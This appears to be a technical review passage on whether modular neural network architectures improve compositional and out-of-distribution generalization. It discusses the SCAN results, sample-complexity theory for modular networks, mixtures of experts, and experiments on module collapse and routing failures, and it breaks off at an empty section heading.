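# Modularity and generalization in neural networks: evidence on new combinations and unfamiliar data

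## Modules, new combinations and unfamiliar data: the terms of the question

A neural network is modular if it is divided into parts that do different jobs. The network itself is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training runs examples through the network and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, a procedure called gradient descent. This procedure does not require the network to become modular. Researchers have suspected for decades, though, that a modular network would cope better with cases absent from its training data, because it could use familiar parts in new ways instead of learning each case from scratch. Whether this is true depends heavily on how "part" and "new case" are defined.

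### Modules and modular architectures

One toy problem has 16 parts, each a grid of numbers. Each task uses three of the parts, and the sum of their grids gives the weights of a very small network that turns inputs into outputs. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained networks on problems of this type. The network being trained receives an input and a description of the task, and its output should match the small network's.

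A module is a part of a network with its own parameters, meant to do one sub-task and to be reusable. For the toy problem, a designer might provide 16 modules, one per part, and add a routing mechanism that switches on three of them for each task. A network has a modular architecture if its designer divided it into modules, whatever the modules end up doing. In the review *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Salatiello (2026) writes such a network as f(x) = φ(m₁(x), …, m_M(x)), where each mᵢ is a module and φ covers both the routing and the rule for merging the modules' results. Routing can be hard, with each module either on or off, or soft, with every module contributing to some degree. Hard routing saves computation, but ordinary gradient descent cannot train it from end to end. Soft routing can be trained that way but takes more computation.

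The merging rule matters because the parts in the toy problem combine inside the weights, before the small network has computed anything, so adding up the outputs of 16 separate modules would give wrong answers. In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) use an architecture that fits this case, a hypernetwork, which is a network that generates the weights of another network. The hypernetwork's modules are the stored grids.

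A monolithic network has no built-in division, and all of it takes part in every task.

A decomposition is the way a task splits into parts, or the way a network assigns those parts to modules. Specialization is the degree to which each module handles its own part and no other. A designer can fix the number of modules at 16 and choose their wiring, but training may still leave module 5 with half of part 5 and half of part 9. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* that the design guarantees that modules can combine but not that they specialize. In the worst case, some modules go unused while others take on several parts, a failure that researchers call collapse. Schug and colleagues point out that modular architectures are usually flexible enough to fit every training combination the way a monolithic network would, and that they often do.

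The modules discussed so far were designed, but modules can also form in training, when a network that began without divisions develops groups of units that do separate jobs. Salatiello calls the first kind architectural and the second emergent, and adds an implicit kind, the layers and units that nearly every network has, which is too common to help with the question here. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) covers both architectural and emergent modules. It reports that a noise-motivated penalty during training produces modular connections. A separate experiment builds the modules in beforehand and compares the result with a fully connected network of the same size and with a network that has a bottleneck. The targets have the form f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)], so each input needs its own function before the results are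 added. For a bell-shaped target, the right inner functions are quadratic, and the two built-in modules learned quadratics, up to a shift and a scale. The modular network then generalized far beyond its training data. This is evidence about the effect of modules that someone has put in the right place, but it leaves open whether training would put them there.

### Training on some combinations and testing on the rest

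Sixteen parts taken three at a time make (16 × 15 × 14) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 560 combinations. An experimenter can train a network on a random 420 of them and test it on the other 140. Each part belongs to 105 of the 560, so it will appear in about 79 of the training combinations. The test combinations are new to the network, but their parts are familiar. Success on them is compositional generalization, which *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) defines as responding correctly to novel combinations of familiar components. Many papers call it systematic generalization.

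A network trained on 420 of the 560 three-part combinations of 16 parts would score perfectly in training if it stored 420 separate answers, but it would fail on the other 140. If it instead stored the 16 parts and the rule of addition, it would get all 560 right, with the same training error. A network could also do fairly well on held-out combinations by blending the answers to similar ones, since each has 39 neighbours that share two of its three parts, and about 29 of those will be in the training set. Holding out nine tenths of the combinations is a much harder test than holding out a quarter. The gap between storing answers and storing parts also widens as the number of parts grows, since 32 parts make 4,960 three-part combinations.

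(The real experiments are a little messier than the count suggests. In the tasks of Redhardt and colleagues each chosen part also carries a weight between 0.5 and 1.0, and a task may use one or two parts instead of three, so 560 counts only the choices of exactly three.)

The choice of training combinations matters as well as their number. If the experimenter removes every combination that contains part 16, 455 of the 560 threesomes remain for training, but no network could learn to get part 16 right from them. Every part of the task must appear in some training example, a requirement that Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) call compositional support in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*. Six well-chosen threesomes are enough to meet it.

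Compositional support makes a test of new combinations fair, but the test can still be hard. Wiedemer and colleagues trained networks to draw pictures of two simple shapes from their position, shape, size and colour. In one training set, one shape varied freely while the other stayed in a fixed basic form, so every version of each shape appeared, but almost always with the basic form as its partner. They scored the results with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. A monolithic network scored 0.948 on pictures like those in training but −0.500 over all combinations, worse than predicting the average. A compositional model, with a separate function for each shape followed by a rule for overlaying them, scored 0.951 over all combinations. It had a large advantage, because the theory behind it assumes that the overlaying rule is correct from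 the start.

Even a suitable architecture can fail when the training combinations fall into separate groups. Suppose there are four parts, used two at a time, and the training pairs are {1,2} and {3,4}. Every part appears, so there is compositional support, but parts 1 and 2 never appear with parts 3 and 4. Each task's small network has two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the network outputs the sum of the two units. The four parts contribute the weight pairs (2, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−2, 0).

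A trained network could hold parts 1 and 2 exactly as they are and parts 3 and 4 with their entries swapped, as (−1, 0) and (0, −2), and still have zero training error. Nothing changes on {1,2}, and on {3,4} the two units trade places, which leaves their sum the same. But the network fails on {1,4}. The true weights cancel to (0, 0), so the true output is always 0, while the trained network adds (2, 0) to (0, −2) and returns 2 for an input of 1. If {2,3} were added to the training set, this solution would no longer have zero training error, because the true output is again 0 and the swapped version gives 1 for an input of 1.

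Adding {2,3} restores connected support, which means that no group of parts is always separate from the rest in training. Schug and colleagues, who illustrate the point with six parts, link any two sets of training tasks that share a part and require a path of links between every two sets. The pairs {1,2} and {3,4} share nothing, but {2,3} shares a part with each, so it connects them. The condition is used later in a theorem about when a network can recover the parts from data.

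With 16 parts, eight threesomes are enough to include every part and link them all. If an experimenter splits the parts into two groups of eight and never mixes them, there are 112 threesomes to train on, with each part in 21 of them, but the support is still disconnected. Redhardt and colleagues deliberately built some training sets with a part missing and others with two groups kept apart, to compare them with random draws that include every part and link them all.

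### Three kinds of unfamiliar data

A test can differ from training in several ways. It may use a combination of three parts that was held out of training. It may pose a longer or larger problem, such as adding up five parts when training never went beyond three. Or the parts and their combinations may all be familiar while the inputs change. Redhardt and colleagues draw their input numbers uniformly between −1 and 1, so a test on numbers between 1 and 2 would use familiar combinations on inputs where the network has no data. Wiedemer and colleagues divide this last kind further. The test inputs may cover the same range of values in different proportions, which is the best-studied case. They may also fall in a gap inside the training range (interpolation) or beyond its edge (extrapolation).

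The usual terms don't distinguish between these tests. Out-of-distribution generalization means success on data drawn from a different distribution than the training data, and new combinations are one case of it, so a paper that reports an out-of-distribution gain may have run any of these tests. "Compositional" is also ambiguous. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) attribute part of the controversy in their field to disagreement about what the word means. They split it into five tests, which separate recombining known parts from handling sequences longer than any in training.

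The controversy is older than modern networks. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are implausible models of the mind because they work by association and cannot capture the systematic way in which people combine what they know. In an example that Jarvis and colleagues repeat, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" very likely understands "brown cat" too. Thirty years of experiments did not settle much. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) lists one from 1998 in which networks did not always generalize to new pairs, and two from 2007 and 2009 in which they behaved systematically on language.

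Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 artificial commands that gave the dispute a common test. A network reads a command such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" and writes out the actions (turn left twice, jump, walk three times). They tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a command word by word, and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways. The table gives test accuracy on each split for the configuration that did best on that split and for the one that did best overall.

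| How the test commands differ from training | Best for that split | Best overall configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of all commands | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations, after training on it alone | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on it alone | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The right-hand column is the most instructive because the design stays fixed while the score ranges from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The last two rows even come from the same kind of test. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the training data, where the action for turning left also occurs inside other commands, such as "walk left and jump left", but the action for jumping occurs only with the command "jump" by itself. In terms of the four-part example, "jump" is a separate group that is never combined with the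 rest. The comparison is loose because SCAN commands are not sums of weight grids, but the remedy is similar. With 8 combined "jump" commands in training, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%.

A failure on longer sequences is harder to interpret. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) notes that long sequences are notoriously difficult for these networks. When Lake and Baroni told the best network for that split how long each answer should be, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so a good part of the failure came from stopping too early and had little to do with recombining words. Image generators produce convincing new pairings of known concepts, but Redhardt and colleagues, summarizing earlier studies, report that the generators do worse as the number of concepts in one picture grows. *Jump to better conclusions*, a direct reply to Lake and Baroni, argues that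 SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. Success on one kind of unfamiliar data is therefore weak evidence about another, and any claim that modules help needs to specify the test.

### Where opinion divides

Some researchers hold that modules matched to the task reduce the data needed, because the network learns each part once instead of learning every combination. Others answer that a modular architecture is not enough, because training seldom finds the right parts unless someone supplies the decomposition or pushes the network strongly towards it. Redhardt and colleagues take a third view, that large ordinary networks trained on enough well-chosen combinations recombine parts without any built-in modules. A question underlying all three views is whether better generalization could itself make gradient training select networks that decompose. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026)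 report in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that standard training rarely produces compositional internal structure, and that it remains unclear how or why such structure forms.

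## The case that modules matched to the task need fewer examples

A designer who knows how a task divides into parts can build the same division into the network. The main argument for doing so is that the network then needs fewer training examples. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified neural network mathematically in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*. They conclude that sample complexity, the number of training examples a network needs to reach a given error, grows exponentially with the dimension of the input for a monolithic network but not for a modular network that matches the task.

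### Why a monolithic network needs so many

The intrinsic dimension, m, is what matters here. It is the number of independent values needed to describe an input. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, but if every photograph in a collection shows the same lamp and only its height, angle and brightness change, m is 3.

The derivation replaces the network with a formula that is linear in its parameters:

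f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_pφ_p(x)

The φ's are features, which are fixed functions of the input, and training adjusts only the p weights. The target function has the same form but uses many more features than the network has. The theory treats the feature values as random draws from a bell curve.

Each training example supplies one equation for the p unknown weights, so the network needs more than p examples to determine them. The missing features' share of the output also acts as noise. If that share has variance σ², a standard least-squares calculation for independent, normally distributed features gives an expected test error of σ²(n − 1)/(n − p − 1) with n examples. With 100 weights, the error is 1.10σ² for 1,100 examples and 12.1σ² for 110. An accurate network therefore needs enough features to make σ² small and comfortably more examples than features.

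The number of features that matter grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, m. Suppose the target varies along each dimension in one of five ways, such as waves of five different frequencies, and every combination can occur. There are then 25 combinations in two dimensions and 9,765,625 in ten. Each combination has its own weight, so the number of examples needed also grows as 5^m. The first theorem of Boopathy and colleagues gives the expected test loss as a function of m, p and n, and it implies that the n needed for a fixed loss grows like C^m, with C greater than 1.

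*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* compares the theory with real networks on an artificial task whose targets are sums of sine waves, one wave per module. According to the first author's summary, the theory predicted the main trends. The loss stayed the same when the number of modules in the target changed, and it rose less than proportionally with m. It also showed double descent, in which the test loss falls, rises to a peak where the numbers of parameters and examples are about equal, and then falls again. The least-squares formula has the same peak because its denominator approaches zero when n is close to p.

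### Why a sum of modules escapes

Now suppose that the target is a sum of k simpler functions:

y(x) = y₁(U₁x) + y₂(U₂x) + … + y_k(U_kx)

Each U is a projection, a matrix with b rows and m columns that turns the m input numbers into b numbers. For example, a household's electricity use might depend on ten measurements and be divided into five uses that each depend on two of them. Heating might depend only on the outdoor temperature and the thermostat, and lighting only on the hour and the date. Then m is 10, b is 2 and k is 5.

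A modular network can copy this form, with one module per function and a projection in front of each. If every two-dimensional function has 25 possible features, the five modules have 125 weights to learn in total, while a network that allows for every combination of the ten measurements has nearly ten million. Adding measurements does not increase the modules' 125 weights, as long as five functions of two numbers still describe the task.

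The second theorem gives the expected test loss of such a modular network. When n is greater than p, m drops out of the formula, so the number of examples needed to reach a fixed loss depends on b but not on m.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* cites this work and illustrates the saving by treating a network with built-in modules as a fully connected one with some weights fixed at zero. The modular network can therefore represent fewer functions. Fully connecting two successive layers of 40 units takes 1,600 weights, but dividing them into four separate modules, each with 10 units per layer, takes 400. The restriction helps only if the network can still represent the target function. If the heating also depended on the hour, no setting of the five modules would fit the data exactly.

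Each module also needs enough capacity to learn its part of the task. The same paper reports an experiment on networks with four modules followed by three fully connected layers, trained on four independent functions of one variable each. Modules with at least two layers could learn their whole function, up to a scale factor. When the modules were shallower, the fully connected layers computed part of the functions, and the separation between functions was lost.

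### Testing the derivation

The independence from m holds only when examples outnumber parameters (n > p). Otherwise, the modular network's test loss still grows linearly with m. The proof also requires p to be greater than mb, the number of entries in one projection, so n must exceed mb. For b = 2, that means more than 20 examples at m = 10 and more than 2,000 at m = 1,000. This linear growth is much slower than exponential growth, but the number of examples needed still depends on the dimension.

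The exponential growth for monolithic networks is less secure, because the theory assumes it. In the theory, the i-th feature has size λᵢ, and the effect of m comes from an assumption about how these sizes change as m rises. The five-frequency example also assumed exponential growth, by letting every combination of frequencies occur. If the target is instead a polynomial of degree six or less, the number of possible terms rises from 8,008 at m = 10 to 230,230 at m = 20, whereas 5^m rises from 9.8 million to 95 trillion. For large m, the polynomial count grows roughly as the sixth power of m, which is fast but not exponential.

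A third simplification concerns the modules themselves. All of them share the same features and differ only in their weights, so the weights simply add up:

φ(x)·W₁ + φ(x)·W₂ = φ(x)·(W₁ + W₂)

This explains why the predicted loss does not change with the number of modules. Taken literally, it also means that a network in which one module does all the work is no different from one in which two modules share it. The theory therefore cannot describe specialization or collapse, which are the main worries about modular networks in practice.

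The most important assumption is that the network is linear in its parameters. In a real network the features change during training, which can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) considers a very simple target, the output of a single neuron, which depends on the input through only one direction. Networks that are linear in their parameters cannot learn this target from a number of examples polynomial in the input dimension, but gradient descent on the actual network often can. A proof that networks of this linear kind need a great many examples is therefore weak evidence that ordinary monolithic networks do.

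Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning sum of diverse features*, study nearly the same kind of target as Boopathy and colleagues, a sum of M functions that each depend on a one-dimensional projection of a d-dimensional input. They prove that gradient descent can train a plain network with one hidden layer and no modules to learn a large class of such targets from about M·d^(r−1) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here r is the information exponent, the lowest degree that appears when each function is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials. The higher r is, the weaker the signal for gradient descent at the start of training. Methods with fixed features need at least about d^q examples, where q is the highest degree. With d = 100, M = 10, r = 3 and q = 6, and ignoring constants, the network needs about 100,000 examples and fixed-feature methods need at least a trillion.

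During training, the hidden neurons in this network turn towards the separate directions of the target, so that different neurons come to handle different parts of it. A monolithic network can therefore find this kind of decomposition without a designer specifying it. However, the proof requires that the directions are almost perpendicular to one another, that the functions are polynomials with r above 2, and that the two layers train one after the other, the first on a simplified loss.

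Matched modules would still need far fewer examples in this case if someone supplied the ten directions. A polynomial of degree six has seven coefficients, so only 70 numbers would be left to learn, and a few hundred examples should be plenty. Most of the 100,000 examples are used to find the directions. The saving from modules therefore depends largely on whether someone supplies the directions or the network has to find them, which the second theorem barely addresses.

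### A separation that does not rely on linearity

Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* that modules can help even when the networks learn their own features. They study a mixture of experts, a modular architecture in which a router sends each input to one or more small networks called experts. The inputs fall into clusters, and the target output is the sum of two functions, one specific to the input's cluster and one common to all clusters. The common function has a different coefficient in each cluster, and the coefficients add up to zero. In the simplest case, the coefficient is positive in cluster 1 and negative in cluster 2.

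A single network trains on both clusters together. Cluster 1 pushes its neurons towards the common function and cluster 2 pushes them away by the same amount, so the neurons learn the private functions instead. Kawata and colleagues prove for one such example that no neuron's overlap with the common function's direction ever exceeds about 1/√d, again ignoring logarithmic factors. This is roughly the overlap a random direction has by chance.

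The mixture of experts gets round the cancellation in stages:

1. The experts start with random weights, so each happens to lie a little closer to one cluster's private function. Early training turns this small lead into a large one.
2. The router uses the differences between experts to learn which of them should receive which cluster.
3. The experts start again from fresh random weights, and each now trains only on its own cluster. The common function no longer cancels there, so the expert can learn it along with the private one.
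4. A final fit sets the output weights of each expert.

The whole procedure takes about d^(r−1) examples, the same order as learning one function of a single projection. The router is trained without cluster labels.

However, both the data and the training are special. The coefficients cancel exactly, and each cluster has its own centre, which the router can detect. The procedure also changes its routing rule halfway through. The algorithm draws a new example at every step of its first and third stages, which ran for 3.5 million and 10 million steps in the simulation with d = 200, two clusters and eight experts.

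The modules also have a different function from those of Boopathy and colleagues. They divide up the inputs, so an input from cluster 1 goes only to the experts for cluster 1. The theorem covers further data from the same clusters, so it supports the claim that modules can reduce the number of examples needed, but it does not cover new combinations of parts.

### Choosing the projections

Boopathy and colleagues use a learning rule that chooses the projections before the main training starts, rather than assuming that ordinary training will find the right ones. The rule looks for projections that let the network fit the data with small weights.

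The reasoning is that a wrong projection discards information that the module needs. If two training examples have target outputs 1 and −1, and one projection gives them the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), then the weights (1, −1) fit both examples and have a squared length of 2. A worse projection drops most of what distinguishes the examples and gives them nearly identical features, (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.14). The network can still fit both, but only with large weights that magnify the small difference, and their squared length is about 200. The rule would favor the first projection.

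In general, the smallest weights that fit the training data have squared length yᵀG⁻¹y, where y is the list of target outputs and G is a table of how similar the features are for each pair of examples. The features depend on the projections, so G does too, and gradient descent can adjust the projections to make yᵀG⁻¹y smaller. The network then trains in the usual way, starting from the adjusted projections.

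A rule of this kind should favour the true projections when the target is a sum of simple functions, since few other projections would allow such a simple fit. For the sine-wave task, the first author's summary includes a two-dimensional map in which the learned modules line up closely with the true ones, but modules that start from random values do not.

The rule still relies a good deal on the designer. It searches for the contents of the projections, but the designer has already made the network a sum of modules with low-dimensional inputs.

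### What the experiments found

Boopathy and colleagues compared a monolithic network, a modular network with ordinary training and a modular network trained with their rule. They used two versions of the sine-wave task, which they call linear and nonlinear, and Compositional CIFAR-10, in which each input combines several small photographs and the network must classify each one. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, such as ships and frogs. One Compositional CIFAR-10 test used combinations that were absent from training, and another added noise to the inputs. The table gives results from *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* for the nonlinear sine task, where lower is better, and for the two picture tests, where higher is better.

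| Test | Monolithic | Modular, ordinary training | Modular, with the learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear sine task, test loss | 1.302 | 0.555 | 0.393 |
| Pictures, new combinations, accuracy | 42.56% | 45.26% | 49.90% |
| Pictures, added noise, accuracy | 39.47% | 43.07% | 46.95% |

The three networks rank in the same order in every row, but the modular architecture's share of the improvement varies. On the sine task, the architecture accounts for 0.747 of the total improvement of 0.909. On new combinations of pictures, it accounts for 2.7 of the 7.3 percentage points, and the learning rule adds the other 4.6.

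On the linear sine task, the monolithic network even beat the modular network trained in the ordinary way. The theory gives no reason to expect this, since both tasks are sums of modules and the architecture has the right form. The most likely explanation is that ordinary training made poor use of the modules, a problem later research examined directly.

The gap in the picture results is also smaller than the theory predicts. If one network needed exponentially many examples in m and the other needed a constant number, the gap at high dimension should be enormous. A seven-point gap is useful, but many changes to a network's design or training could produce one of that size, so it does little to confirm the theorem. The sine task is closer to the theory's assumptions and shows a much larger gap.

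The measurements of sample complexity are hard to interpret because the loss thresholds are high. In the version of the theory that the researchers fitted to their sine-wave results, a network that always answers zero has a loss of about 1.15. One of their plots counts the examples needed to reach a loss of 1.2, and another uses 1.5. If the fitted constant carries over to those plots, a network that always answers zero would meet both thresholds without training. Trained networks can do worse than this when they have about as many parameters as examples, so the plots come closer to measuring how many examples it takes for training to stop doing harm than how many it takes to learn the task.

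Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) state the result more strongly in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, a position paper in favour of many small specialized models. They write that matching modules to the task can make a constant number of samples sufficient on controlled benchmarks, even for high-dimensional inputs. Boopathy and colleagues, however, acknowledge that the dependence on dimension did not vanish in their own experiments. This could be because real networks often have more parameters than training examples, and in that regime the theorem predicts a loss that grows with m. It could also be because each projection has mb entries, so there are more entries to learn as the dimension grows, even when the functions applied to the projected inputs stay as simple as before.

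## The case that a modular architecture is not enough

In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, the monolithic network outperformed the modular one on the linear sine task, which suggested that ordinary training can fail to make good use of modules that match the task. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested whether training gives each module the right role. They designed tasks with known parts, so they could compare the modules that training produced with the ones it should have produced.

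### Tasks with known rules

Each task is a set of rules. An example contains an input x and a label c that names the rule for turning x into the correct output. Suppose x is the pair (1, 2). If c stands for addition, the output is 3, and if c stands for multiplication, it is 2. The network receives both x and c, so its input always identifies the right rule.

In the simplest version, x is a pair of random numbers and each rule has two weights of its own:

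y = α_c·x₁ + β_c·x₂

If rule 1 has the weights (1, −2) and rule 2 has (0.5, 1), the input (2, 1) gives 0 under rule 1 and 2 under rule 2. This version suits modules that are small feedforward networks, which pass numbers in one direction from input to output. Mittal and colleagues also wrote versions for recurrent and attention modules, both with training sequences of ten items. In the recurrent version, the rule can change at every step and determines how the running state changes. In the version for attention modules, the kind used in transformers, each item has its own rule, which determines which two other items to look up and how to add their values. Every version has a regression form, in which the network predicts y, and a classification form, in which it predicts only the sign of y.

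They compared four types of network. Three of them have R modules for R rules and produce a weighted average of the modules' outputs, ŷ = p₁ŷ₁ + … + p_Rŷ_R. These three differ only in where the weights come from.

| Network | Modules | Source of the weights p |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | one large network | none |
| Modular | one per rule | a confidence score from each module, based on x and c |
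| Modular, routing by rule only | one per rule | a separate router, based on c alone |
| Oracle | one per rule | the experimenter: 1 for the module that belongs to rule c, 0 for the others |

Mittal and colleagues prove that, with enough capacity, each network in the table can compute everything that the networks below it can. The ordinary modular network can therefore represent the oracle's solution, since its modules only have to produce scores that equal c whatever x is. When it does worse than the oracle, training is probably the cause.

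The experiment covered five numbers of rules, from 2 to 32, and five network sizes, for both regression and classification. Each setting had five random sets of rules and five random starts, giving 1,250 runs for each type of network on each version of the data. The four types of network, with two variants of the attention data, bring the total to about 20,000 runs. The networks being compared had roughly the same number of parameters, so a network with 32 modules had 32 small ones, and an idle module wasted its share of the parameters.

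### Measuring collapse and specialization

Let p(m) be the average weight of module m over all the data. If R rules are equally common and each has its own module, every p(m) is 1/R. One of the two collapse measures, Collapse-Worst, looks at the least used module:

C_W = 1 − R · min p(m)

It is 0 when all modules are used equally and 1 when at least one is unused. The other, Collapse-Avg, measures underuse across all the modules.

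Specialization needs a different measure, because modules can share the work equally without dividing it sensibly. Inverse mutual information compares the active module with the rule in force:

S = 1 − I(m; r) / log R

Here I(m; r) is the mutual information between module and rule, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. S is 0 if the active module identifies the rule exactly and 1 if it gives no information about the rule.

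Suppose there are four equally likely rules. Module 1 handles rule 1, module 2 handles rule 2, module 3 is never active, and module 4 handles rules 3 and 4. The average weights are 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0.5, so C_W = 1 − 4 × 0 = 1. For S, each rule always goes to the same module, so the mutual information equals the information in the choice of module. Modules 1 and 2 are each chosen a quarter of the time, which gives 2 bits, and module 4 is chosen half the time, which gives 1 bit, so the average is 1.5 bits. Identifying one of four rules takes 2 bits, so S = 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25. Half a bit is missing because knowing that module 4 is active doesn't tell us whether the rule is 3 or 4.

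The same formulas give the following values for other ways of dividing up four rules.

| Division of the work | Collapse-Worst | Inverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 |
| One module idle, one with two rules | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |
| One module does everything | 1 | 1 |

Mittal and colleagues add two measures of specialization. Alignment is the distance between the table of activation probabilities and the nearest one-to-one assignment of modules to rules. Adaptation tests whether the modules' shares of the work follow the rules' frequencies when some rules become rarer. In the example with the idle module, if the four rules have frequencies 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the modules have shares 0.4, 0.3, 0 and 0.3. After both lists are sorted, their absolute differences add up to 0.2, while a perfect division would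 give 0.

Collapse-Worst is a severe measure, especially when there are many rules. With 32 rules, if one module is unused and another handles two rules, Collapse-Worst is still 1, although inverse mutual information is only about 0.01. A rise in Collapse-Worst with more rules could therefore reflect a fairly harmless flaw, unless the other measures rise as well.

### What the 20,000 networks showed

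For each task, Mittal and colleagues gave a vote to the network with the best average result over five random starts. The oracle won most of the votes. It also learned faster than the others, and its advantage held on both ordinary test data and their out-of-distribution tests. Dividing the network into modules therefore helped when the division was correct.

The ordinary modular network did better than the monolithic one overall, but usually by a small margin. As the number of rules grew, it fell further behind the oracle and all the measures of collapse and poor specialization rose, so the trend is not specific to Collapse-Worst. With only a few rules, the monolithic network did about as well as the modular ones and sometimes better. This is unsurprising, since one network can easily learn two rules when it receives the label c. The modules receive c too, so a module that handles two rules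 can still get both right if it has enough capacity.

The network that routed by rule alone performed better than the ordinary modular network and collapsed less, so part of the problem is that the ordinary network bases its routing on x, which contains no information about the rule. But the rule-only network's specialization was only marginally better, and it still collapsed, more so as the number of rules grew. Its router only had to learn a one-to-one assignment between c and the modules, yet gradient descent often failed to find one, which is the study's strongest evidence that the difficulty lies in training. Mittal and colleagues conclude that modular networks need an additional push towards specialization, such as a penalty for uneven use of modules.

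The small lead of ordinary modular networks over monolithic ones is harder to interpret. Mittal and colleagues note that such gains may come from easier optimization instead of specialization. Because the modules were poorly specialized, easier optimization is at least as plausible an explanation here as specialization.

Mittal and colleagues trained on fresh examples at every step, for a total of 25.6 million in the feedforward version and 128 million sequences in the others, so their experiment cannot test whether modules save data. With scarce data, a modular network might have a larger lead, or it might overfit more. The researchers also tuned no hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate), and they always gave the network as many modules as there were rules, a number a designer would not usually know. The rules were simple, with linear formulas and no noise in the answers.

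The out-of-distribution tests were also mild. They either doubled the variance of the input numbers or changed the length of the sequences, from 10 in training to between 3 and 30. None held back particular combinations of rules. The feedforward version had nothing to combine, because each example used a single rule. In the sequence versions, 32 rules can fill ten steps in about 10¹⁵ ways, so nearly every test sequence was new, but only in the way that a randomly held-out fifth of the SCAN commands is new. The study shows that training often fails to find the right parts, but it didn't test how well a network with the right parts handles combinations deliberately kept out of training.

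### Why routing is hard to learn

Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues had already described the likely cause in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019). They study networks with hard routing, in which a router picks a module, applies it and uses the result to pick the next one. The router is typically trained by reinforcement learning, which makes choices that lead to correct answers more likely. At the start, the modules compute nothing useful, so the router gets no useful feedback on which choices were good. Meanwhile, the modules receive an arbitrary mixture of inputs and cannot become good at any of them. Rosenbaum and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, and in their experience it can leave a network permanently at chance performance.

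Even if training settles, it may settle on too few modules. Rosenbaum and colleagues illustrate this with data that lie along two lines. To put numbers on their example, suppose the lines are y = x and y = −x, with x equal to 1 or −1, and each module multiplies x by a learned slope. Module A starts with slope 0.2 and module B with slope 3. On the first line, A has a squared error of 0.64 and B has 4. On the second, A has 1.44 and B has 16. So the router sends everything to A, which trains on both lines and ends up with slope 0 and a squared error of 1 on each.

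The ideal solution, with A at −1 and B at 1, has no error. But B is untrained, so its errors are still 4 and 16, and moving either line to B makes the result worse. B becomes the better choice for the first line only after its slope drops below 2. The slope cannot drop unless the router keeps choosing B despite the bad results, so a small lead at the start becomes permanent.

Routing depended heavily on outside labels in two experiments by Rosenbaum and colleagues, one on photographs in groups of five classes and the other on language inference with three possible answers. Routing worked when the router received a label for the group or the type of sentence. With only the input, a single router scored at chance on the photographs and 0% on the language task, where it kept choosing a fourth answer that existed only for technical reasons. Giving each layer its own router, or fixing the number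 of steps, let some training methods settle, but the results stayed about 30% below those with labels. Most methods that settled with one router per layer did so by collapsing.

In one of their designs, nearly all the training methods led to collapse, but the network still performed as well as an ordinary one without routing. A collapsed network is in effect a smaller monolithic network, which is good enough for some tasks.

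The opposite failure is overfitting. If three modules multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8, and the router can chain up to three of them, it can produce 19 different slopes. It can then use a different slope for each small region of the input, which fits the noise in the data very well. In one language experiment, a routed network and an ordinary one both exceeded 99.5% accuracy in training, but the routed one was about 10% worse on the test. Rosenbaum and colleagues describe a dilemma of flexibility, in which a rigid router tends to collapse and a flexible one tends to overfit. Mittal and colleagues used unlimited data, which hid the tendency to overfit.

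The remedies so far are partial. According to the survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023), researchers have given the router a different learning rate from the modules, added a penalty that spreads the load across modules, and rewarded the router for varied choices. Some set the router's learning rate lower than the modules' and others set it higher, which suggests that nobody has a general recipe. Rosenbaum and colleagues also found that plain gradient descent worked best for routing. More elaborate optimizers could fail completely, because their running statistics for each parameter become misleading when the path through the network changes. Mittal and colleagues used Adam, which keeps such statistics, but with soft routing, where the problem may be milder. Their networks might have specialized somewhat better with other settings.

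Spreading inputs across all the modules also does not guarantee that they specialize. *Independent Modular Networks* (2023) points out that several modules may encode the same concept, so specialization can collapse even when a network uses all its modules. The usual checks miss this because they measure only how often each module is active. Inverse mutual information would catch some of these cases, but it requires knowing the true rules, which are rarely available outside invented tasks.

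### Separate modules that do not specialize

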